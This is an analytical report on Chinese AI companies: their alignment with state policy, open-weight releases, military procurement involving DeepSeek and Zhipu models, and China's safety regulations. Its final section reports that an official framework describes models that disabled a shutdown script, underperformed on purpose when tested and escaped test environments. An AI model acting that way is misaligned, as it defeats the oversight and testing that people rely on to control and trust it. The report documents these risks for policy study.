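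The evidence about punishment is strongest for the older platforms, which were fined or had affiliates that were punished. Nye and Sun describe the younger AI companies as "policy-native", meaning their founders designed the funding, hardware and products to suit the state from the start. These founders were not punished themselves, so they would have had to learn from the punishment of others. That is plausible, but Nye and Sun cite no founder or internal document to support it.

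The resources Nye and Sun point to are subsidised computing, public contracts and regulatory approval. They think companies keep their access to these partly through *biaotai*, a public declaration of loyalty to a policy. During the annual session of parliament in March 2026, Lei Jun of Xiaomi and Zhou Hongyi of the software company 360 submitted proposals on topics such as computing for AI services and standards for humanoid robots. These topics closely matched the state's list of technical bottlenecks. But a proposal takes little effort to write, and a company that makes both AI models and hardware could profit from new policies on either.

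Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, adds that American export controls strengthen this system, because companies cut off from foreign chips need the state more. For example, Beijing can approve or refuse Nvidia imports. But some companies depend on the state less than others, since Alibaba has little need for vouchers and DeepSeek has turned investors away.

The claim that companies conform in advance is the hardest to prove. Proof requires a case where a company, without being ordered to, did something for the state that it would not have done for profit. Nye and Sun make an even stronger claim: "Today, alignment is the primary objective; profit follows." One of their main examples is the RMB 380 billion investment plan that Alibaba announced a week after the symposium. A company can hardly draw up a plan of that size in a week, so the meeting probably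 does more to explain when Alibaba announced the plan than why it decided to invest.

### DeepSeek's 10,000 chips

DeepSeek is a better test because it made its most important choices before it was famous. High-Flyer, the hedge fund founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent RMB 200 million on computing in 2019 and RMB 1 billion in 2021, before the American chip controls. Nye and Sun think Liang foresaw a national shortage of computing power. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Scanlon (2025) instead argues that a government crackdown on speculative investment in 2021 forced High-Flyer to move into AI.

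The people around Liang did not see his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster as a response to policy. One business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who couldn't explain what the cluster was for, according to Fortune (2025). The partner had thought that only giants like ByteDance or Alibaba could build one. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang, cites an estimate that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 such chips.

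High-Flyer was spending its own money, and its engineers watched their costs. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), their paper on the cluster, describes 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in a configuration that cost roughly half as much to build as Nvidia's own. It reached about 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's system and used less than 60 percent of the power.

Scanlon's explanation doesn't account for High-Flyer's first purchases, which came two years before the 2021 crackdown. But most of the spending came in 2021, when, according to Nye and Sun, the fund faced growing political danger. It managed more than RMB 100 billion, and the public increasingly resented computerised trading. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would concentrate its resources on AGI, and an executive said AGI was "not for stock trading". Ten months later, Chinese exchanges publicly censured a leading competitor, Lingjun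 Investment, and suspended its account.

This is the best evidence that DeepSeek anticipated the state. But April 2023 was five months after ChatGPT appeared, when companies worldwide were starting to build language models. Liang told 暗涌Waves a month later that the motives were curiosity and research into general intelligence. Few founders would tell a journalist that they were escaping a regulator, so his account isn't conclusive. High-Flyer already used AI for trading and had the money to indulge Liang's interest, so commercial and personal motives are enough to explain why it bought the chips. The public break with stock trading in 2023 may well have had a political motive too.

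Official favour came later and was not very exclusive. Zhejiang certified DeepSeek as a "national high-tech enterprise" in December 2023. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have this status, which brings tax breaks and access to grants. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. Scanlon mistakenly dates the meeting to early 2024, which would mean that the leadership had picked out DeepSeek before its success.

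### Who chose open weights?

DeepSeek began releasing its models openly before official policy endorsed the practice. By the time of R1, it had committed to doing so for all its models, according to ChinaTalk's introduction to a translated interview with Liang. The State Council did not endorse open-source models until August 2025, and the government work report followed in March 2026.

Openness in a broader sense had been official policy for years. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) named "open-source and open" as one of four basic principles, along with "market-dominant". An earlier plan, which CSET translated as *Internet Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, supported open-source software and hardware platforms. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the officials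 who wrote the 2017 plan couldn't have known that large language models were coming. They had in mind companies, universities and the military sharing their research. DeepSeek's openness therefore fit state policy in principle, but nobody had asked the company to publish the weights of its best models.

It could also have been following the example of other companies rather than a government plan. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese laboratories began by building on open models from the American company Meta. By the end of 2024, Alibaba and Tencent were also developing open models.

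Firms have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. Webster writes that open releases draw attention from investors and recruits, and that firms with too few chips struggle to serve many users while also training the next model. If other companies run the model on their own computers, its developer needs fewer chips. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that staff told him open releases bring useful feedback from outside programmers. A company like Meituan can then keep for itself a version adapted to its own products.

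*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission of the US Congress, describes a national strategy instead. It argues that China "has opted to go all in" on open source, and that widespread use brings improvements that lead to still wider use. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen. China does benefit from this, but the benefit doesn't show who made the decision, because a few companies choosing openness for their own reasons would have produced the same numbers.

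The order of events is consistent with the state adopting openness after it had already worked. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders seemed surprised by DeepSeek's success. State media then praised the company. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke finds that Beijing made openness more central to its AI policy after DeepSeek's V3 model attracted worldwide attention. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* similarly says the government took up a strategy that was already succeeding, and warns that the government will also decide how long the strategy lasts. Now that openness is official policy, it will be harder to tell whether the next company to publish a model is following government policy or DeepSeek's example.

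### "A free-for-all, not a central plan"

The main alternative to Nye and Sun's thesis is that private companies lead and governments compete to attract them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab tested this in *China's AI Landscape*, subtitled "a free-for-all, not a central plan", using more than 6,000 records filed in China's model registry up to November 2025. Developers must file generative AI services in the registry before offering them to the public.

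Private companies have dominated both building and deploying models since 2023. State-owned companies filed far fewer models. China Mobile filed three, China Telecom five and the computer group Inspur seven. Universities and government offices mostly filed specialised tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University. State bodies were also slow to use AI for anything ambitious. Qian found seven customer service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals, but only three entries that resembled AI agents.

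The products that companies chose to build are better evidence of how closely they follow the state than the number of models. All four big internet platforms filed services for making "virtual humans", which can present goods in online shopping broadcasts. In their filings, Alibaba focused on e-commerce and Tencent on entertainment, in line with their existing businesses. Virtual shop assistants aren't among the priority fields for Shanghai's vouchers, and the big platforms would probably have neglected them if they put political loyalty before profit.

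Local governments have a strong influence on where companies file. Five provinces account for more than 80 percent of development and deployment, and many of their cities pay for each successful filing:

| Place | Reward, RMB million |
|---|---|
| Xuhui District, Shanghai, 2023 | Up to 2 |
| Xuhui District, Shanghai, 2025 | Up to 5 |
| Dozens of cities in the five provinces | 0.5 to 5 |
| Hangzhou, for a foundation model trained on at least 10 billion tokens | 50 |

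These rewards can be large compared with the cost of a small project. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, less than Xuhui's top reward of about $715,000. Hangzhou's threshold is also low, since DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 1,500 times as many tokens. Some companies may register a model mainly to collect the money, and Qian warns against using the number of filings to measure innovation.

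The registry covers only services for the Chinese public, so it omits military work, internal company tools and products sold only abroad. It rarely lists updated versions, and it counts DeepSeek's whole family of models as a single entry. Filings also don't explain why a company built a model.

Qian's findings are strong evidence against the idea that Beijing assigns the work. They are much weaker evidence against Nye and Sun's thesis, which is already about private companies. A start-up that moves to Shanghai and files a model for a reward is responding to the state while remaining private and competitive. The two accounts differ over how much such incentives change what a company builds, and the case of virtual humans supports Qian's.

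Lambert's visits support Qian's account. Lambert found no hint that China's top leaders influenced technical decisions, and wrote, "There's no master plan". Local governments did help the companies, though Lambert couldn't tell how much this mattered. But visitors see what their hosts choose to show them, and Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, says the companies were also using the trip to promote their models abroad. A lack of orders also wouldn't disprove Nye and Sun's thesis, since they argue that companies act without being told to.

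### Managed pluralism

Yu uses the term "managed pluralism" to describe how competition can be combined with state control. The state sets the conditions in which a variety of companies compete. Planners place new wind farms, solar parks and nuclear plants where data centres will need them, and the government directs university places and funding towards computing and engineering. Domestic chipmakers get what Yu calls a protected runway of procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal advice to state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia.

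On this account, the state shapes companies through the prices and supplies they face, so officials don't need to know which model will succeed and managers don't need to guess what officials want from it. Cheap electricity in Inner Mongolia attracts a company's data centre whether or not its founder is a loyal party member. This explains why Chinese companies differ so much in their products while relying on the same power grid, universities and, increasingly, chipmakers.

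Yu's description is weak because it fits almost any outcome short of complete central planning. Most governments build roads and universities and let companies compete. The description is more specific when the state blocks an alternative, such as by limiting Nvidia imports, because companies and the state can then want different things.

### Where companies and the state disagree

Private firms depart from the state's priorities most clearly in their demand for Nvidia's chips. Beijing wants AI companies to depend less on American hardware, but everyone Lambert met felt held back by a shortage of Nvidia chips and would obviously have bought more. They spoke well of Huawei's chips for running finished models. Graylin and colleagues heard in July 2026 that Huawei was about two generations behind, and that Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class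 hardware abroad. Companies that put the state's priorities first would have moved their training to Chinese chips sooner and accepted worse models.

Firms and the state also conflict over expansion abroad. Chinese users pay little for text-based AI, so laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue in other countries. Central and local governments want to own shares in start-ups, but Graylin reports that companies with international plans often resist because foreign customers and regulators distrust state ownership. Beijing is also reluctant to let its leading AI companies list abroad. Manus went further than most by moving to Singapore and agreeing to sell itself to Meta, but Beijing stopped the sale.

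It is less clear what following the state would mean in a price war, because cutting prices serves one official goal and works against another. DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war in 2024, though Liang said in an interview translated by MR Online that this was an accident. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang note in an article for interest.co.nz that the government has sometimes stepped in against "excessive competition" in industries where profit margins have become too thin. But cheap models also help Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy.

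### How to tell obedience from shared interests

If companies are obeying the state, they should change their behaviour quickly when leaders in Beijing change their minds, even without a new law. If they follow the state only because their interests coincide, they will gradually stop when following it starts to cost them money.

The most direct evidence that a firm was following the state would come from internal records, which outsiders rarely see. Minutes showing that DeepSeek's managers discussed the government's wishes before choosing a licence would support Nye and Sun, but a spreadsheet of expected customers would not. Wasteful investment would be another sign. Nye and Sun cite state-affiliated theorists who warn that companies may invest badly to win official favour, and a company that kept losing money in a field the state favoured would be a better example of obedience than one that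 profited.

Comparing MiniMax with Zhipu can't separate the effect of dependence on the state from the effect of American sanctions. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, while Zhipu has relied on local government investors and on installing its models for Chinese customers. Zhipu's early move to Huawei's chips seems to support the idea that more dependent firms follow the state more closely, but the sanctions also pushed Zhipu toward those chips.

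Changes in policy offer cleaner tests. When Beijing allowed limited imports of Nvidia's H200 in July 2026, deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. A company that had given up Nvidia out of conviction would have turned the offer down. The leadership also praised open source in March 2026, but The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* recounts that by April some laboratories had begun to keep the weights of their newest models private. ChinaTalk predicted that they could not keep training expensive models and giving them away. Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, which Webster thinks was probably a business decision, and ByteDance has long kept its main models closed. None of them seems to have suffered for it. Beijing had encouraged openness without requiring it, so proactive alignment should have made a difference.

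Alibaba's conduct in summer 2026 is ambiguous evidence of how closely firms follow the state. Officials consulted Alibaba and other companies that summer about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. A cautious company would have kept its weights private until the rules were clear, but by August Alibaba was again publishing the weights of its top models and asking outside companies that ran them for a share of the revenue. However, Xi had called for "open source and openness" in a July speech, and Alibaba may have taken its lead from that.

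## Do private AI firms supply the Chinese military?

Some private Chinese companies sell AI to the military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Most of the suppliers that researchers have identified make products such as drones, satellite software and speech recognition. The public evidence about the developers of China's leading models mostly shows that military units want to use their models, many of which anyone can download.

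Accusations against these companies often conflate three situations. A company may sell the military a product or service, which requires its consent. A military unit may download an open-weight model, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. And Chinese law may let the authorities demand a company's help, which is true of every company in the country, whether or not the authorities have made such a demand.

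### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence plans. Xi wants the PLA to get technology from the civilian economy and wants the arms makers to face more competition. Officials now use the term less in public, though their goals for the defence industry seem unchanged.

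The House Select Committee on China describes the policy as harnessing civilian research and business to build a "world class military" by 2049. This describes the ambition fairly, but the results are more uneven. McFaul and colleagues write that private companies still face high barriers and that state-owned arms makers remain protected from competition for major weapons.

The policy relies heavily on incentives. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation. A company that does well on a small public contract may later be invited to bid for work that the PLA never advertises. This work often has higher profit margins than civilian contracts.

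### What the law can require

The National Security Law of 2015 requires organisations to give necessary support to the police, the state security agencies and relevant military bodies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires them to cooperate with intelligence work and keep it secret. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The state can also requisition civilian property if China formally mobilises for war.

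These duties are broad enough to cover a request for unpublished model weights, users' conversations or an engineer's time. A company that refused would be unlikely to win in a Chinese court. There seems to be no public case of the PLA using these laws against an AI developer, but the duty of secrecy means that outsiders would probably not hear of one. The laws are therefore almost no evidence of what any company has actually done.

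### What the contracts show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices announcing the winners of AI-related military contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for keywords and had an OpenAI model classify each notice separately. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. Their definition of "AI-related" includes drones, data processing and virtual reality as well as language models.

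In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them by what they disclose about their ownership:

| Repeat winners | Contracts | Disclosed value, $ million | Average value, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | About 410 | 242.9 | 747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 100.8 | 170,048 |
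| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 43.4 | 161,438 |

Companies reporting no state ownership won about 48 percent of the contracts in the study and 26 percent of the disclosed value. These shares assume that state-owned enterprises won about 410 contracts, a number implied by the study's averages but not given in its text. The PLA buys from many private companies, but it gives the larger contracts to its traditional suppliers.

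These shares are rough. A company counts as private if it doesn't report state ownership, but McFaul and colleagues say many such companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. About a quarter of the notices give no price, and classified contracts are missing. The contracts with prices total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending.

The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives. Another supplier, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military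 system. Tengden's founder had helped design fighter jets at a state-owned aircraft maker, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company.

Two-thirds of the private suppliers were founded after 2010, and most are small. Only five of the repeat contract winners have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. None of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe is a leading model developer, but their sample ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1 and became famous.

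### DeepSeek in military tenders

The PLA began asking for DeepSeek's models soon afterwards. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a report for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters searched separately and found a dozen tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use.

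A report by two committees of the US House of Representatives in November 2026 added more examples, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises:

| Notice | Models requested | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work on a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network without internet access |
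| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" |

In another notice, the PLA sought a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. These documents all record what the PLA wanted to buy. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

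The PLA usually pays other companies rather than the firms that develop the models. Cheung and Lau found that private contractors won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei chips. A contractor like this can download a DeepSeek model, install it on its own servers and sell the result to the PLA without paying or telling DeepSeek.

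DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for the original V3 model forbade military use. A month later, the company released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. DeepSeek may have wanted a licence that programmers already knew, but the change removed the only public sign that it objected to military customers.

A ban on military use might have made little difference. Meta's licence forbade military use of its Llama models, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised. Keeping a model closed also offers limited protection. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covers allegations that China has used the outputs of American models to build military AI, and TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train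 its defense systems* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers affected. Nobody takes this as evidence that these developers wanted to help the PLA.

The US government has made a much stronger accusation against DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went "above and beyond" open-source access (Taipei Times, 2025). According to the official, DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers.

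If DeepSeek did provide those services, it was working for the military as well as publishing models the military could use. But the official was anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data. Even if the data is accurate, the 150 mentions are weak evidence, because a tender can name DeepSeek without involving the company. DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the accusation.

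Some Chinese military researchers doubt that the models are ready for combat. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes suggested dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The experts' technical judgement may not be very reliable, because they reportedly called V3 more compact than R1 when the two have the same number of parameters. Other researchers worry that data could leak or that attackers could manipulate an open model. Engineers at a state-owned aircraft institute were already using DeepSeek for research in 2025.

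### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The accusations against Zhipu concern direct contact with the PLA. The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

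The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits could have been for a sale, a demonstration or a security inspection. IANS mentions no published evidence for the visits and includes no reply from Zhipu. The committees' report has a classified annex, according to the contents page published by the House Homeland Security Committee, so the committees may know more than they can say.

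The bureau would have good reason to be interested. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build working exploits for software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The PLA could already download this model, so if the visits were about AI, the officers probably wanted something that Zhipu had not published, such as help with adapting a model or early access to the next one.

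Two older claims make a connection between Zhipu and the military somewhat more plausible. When the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, it said the company had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Citing a Bloomberg investigation, the German website Dr. Web reported in October 2026 that four of Zhipu's founders had worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, links to Chinese intelligence (Seyfferth, 2026). Their work on the project doesn't show that Zhipu later sold anything to the PLA.

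The 2024 tender for Zhipu's GLM models is just as ambiguous. Installing models for customers is Zhipu's main business, so it could well have done this job itself. But some GLM models are open, so a contractor could have done it instead.

### The Pentagon's list

The US Defense Department keeps a list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that created it. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 companies and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree, and brought the total to 188. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted a version with Alibaba and Baidu in February and withdrawn it within minutes without explanation. Tencent and CATL, both investors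 in DeepSeek, have been on the list since January 2025.

A company can be on the list without having sold anything to the PLA. The legal definition covers "military-civil fusion contributors", which can include companies with research ties to MIIT or premises in a military-civil fusion zone. Many successful Chinese technology companies could qualify. The list also covers only companies that operate in the United States, and the Pentagon removed the ten companies because they did not operate there. A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't work for the PLA.

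The direct penalties are fairly narrow. Listed companies can't win Pentagon contracts, and since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon can't do business with companies that share lobbyists with them (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Listing also raises the risk of Treasury sanctions that would stop Americans from investing. Investors seemed unworried, since Alibaba's American shares fell about 1 percent on the day and Baidu's fell 2 percent.

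Tencent called its listing a mistake in January 2025 and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Fortune reports that Tencent has been seeking removal from the list. Alibaba and Baidu have also rejected the label. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the 2026 additions "discriminatory", according to Al Jazeera's *US lists China’s BYD, Alibaba, Baidu as ‘Chinese military companies’*.

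### How different are American companies?

American AI companies already sell openly to their own military, so a Chinese developer that sold models to the PLA would be doing the same. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined ceiling of $800 million is higher than the total value of all priced contracts in the Chinese sample, although the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese figures leave out secret work.

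The American government can also compel companies, for example by using the Defense Production Act to make them put defence orders ahead of others. The larger difference is that American companies can argue with the military in public. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

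Anthropic has been penalised for its position, and the courts have given it only partial protection. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found one supply chain risk designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another. In a later study of PLA procurement, summarised by The Decoder, CSET researchers think that such conflicts weaken the American military's position in AI.

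No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a PLA request, let alone taken the PLA to court. The PLA may never have asked for anything these firms objected to, or the firms may not have dared to refuse. The secrecy around Chinese military work makes it hard to tell which.

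## What safety rules bind Chinese frontier developers?

Before a Chinese company offers a chatbot to the public, it must satisfy the internet regulator, the CAC, that the model rarely produces forbidden content. No binding Chinese rule requires the company to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or might evade its operators' control. Officials have written about these dangers in growing detail since 2024, but only in non-binding guidance.

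### From finished model to public launch

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, through either an app or an API. The developer of a general chatbot goes through roughly five steps:

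1. It checks its training data, which must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Using personal information requires consent or another legal basis.
2. It carries out a security assessment, which includes putting a large set of test questions to the model.
3. It files its algorithm with the CAC's central office.
4. It files the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.
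5. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number. It must also remove illegal content, retrain the model to correct the problem and report it to the authorities.

*Cybersecurity 2026*, a lawyers' guide (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), calls the third and fourth steps "dual filing". The assessment and filing duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any chatbot that discusses public affairs.

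A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with a local office. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 apps had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, so nearly 500 more followed in the next 14 months. Qian counts more than 6,000 records, probably because that total includes algorithm filings.

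Inspectors can require a company to explain its training data, models and algorithms. If the company breaks the rules, the authorities can punish it under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't cover the violation, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### What the test questions cover

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), explains how to assess a model, which the Interim Measures do not. It took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped to draft this standard, which applies to their own models.

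The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Inciting separatism |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Bias against an age group |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Invading someone's privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

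A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of these, and the developer can distribute the rest as it likes. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks before any filtering.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test whether the model refuses to answer at the right times. One contains questions the model must refuse, and the other contains questions it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question, and has to teach it acceptable answers.

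Under the standard, developers must also sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and spot checks, and update it weekly.

The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and evaluation, so a developer that ignored it would probably struggle to complete its filing. In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

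Most of this serves content security, the official aim of keeping politically forbidden or otherwise illegal material out of online services. Political and discriminatory content gets the most questions and keywords. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC's specialist teams also concentrated on politically sensitive questions when auditing companies. The rules protect users in other ways too, for example by requiring companies to give them an easy way to opt out of having their conversations used for training.

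### What the rules leave out

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months without filing anything. This matters for severe risks because an AI system could escape control or be stolen before its public launch. The Measures also don't mention publishing a model's weights for others to download.

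The content test is also poorly suited to rare but disastrous answers. The 31 risks include promoting terrorism and endangering national security, so instructions for a bomb would count as a bad answer. But with a pass mark of 90 percent, that answer counts the same as any other failure. Tolerating a few failures makes sense when the harm is an offensive joke, but even one correct set of instructions for making a dangerous virus could be unacceptable.

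Tests for severe risks usually measure what a model can do. A tester might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without its help. A model could do well on such tasks and still pass the Chinese test by giving harmless answers to ordinary questions.

In February 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. In it, the committee told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malicious software or help to make biological and chemical weapons (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). None of these appears by name among the 31 risks in the 2025 standard.

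### Severe risks enter official policy

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior party officials that sets economic and social policy, called on China to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the phrase could refer to keeping AI under human control, censoring it, or both. Some observers expected a government institute for frontier safety, but the Carnegie Endowment found no clear sign of one in the months that followed.

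Officials were more specific in 2025. In February, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. At the Politburo's April study session, Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

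TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of severe AI risks. Its first version, from September 2024, already mentioned that AI could help with nuclear and biochemical weapons and could escape human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second, from September 2025, to an instruction manual.

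Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for developing, deploying and using AI, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model. It also proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, and influential research and testing bodies, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025).

In the same month, TC260 issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. *AI Safety in China #23*, from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, notes that the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks.

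### What 2026 added

TC260 published a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 worked on it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more direct about models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. It describes models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. The preface warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can predict and control. These concerns could easily appear in an American lab's safety report.

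Other parts of the framework reflect the state's economic aims. It calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A broken supply chain can make systems less reliable, but that is a very different problem from a model that deceives its testers. Officials can treat both under one heading because *anquan* is such a broad term.

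Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Following it could therefore give a company some protection from future criticism, but developers don't have to meet its recommendations before launching a model.

Later changes to the law were less ambitious. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes them as supporting AI and expanding enforcement. Concordia regards the AI passage as a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers.

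Rules on AI companions, which imitate human personalities, did create such duties. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the agencies loosened the draft overall but strengthened its protection of children. Legal scholars at Nanjing University have separately proposed a short, general AI law, but the proposal has no legal force.

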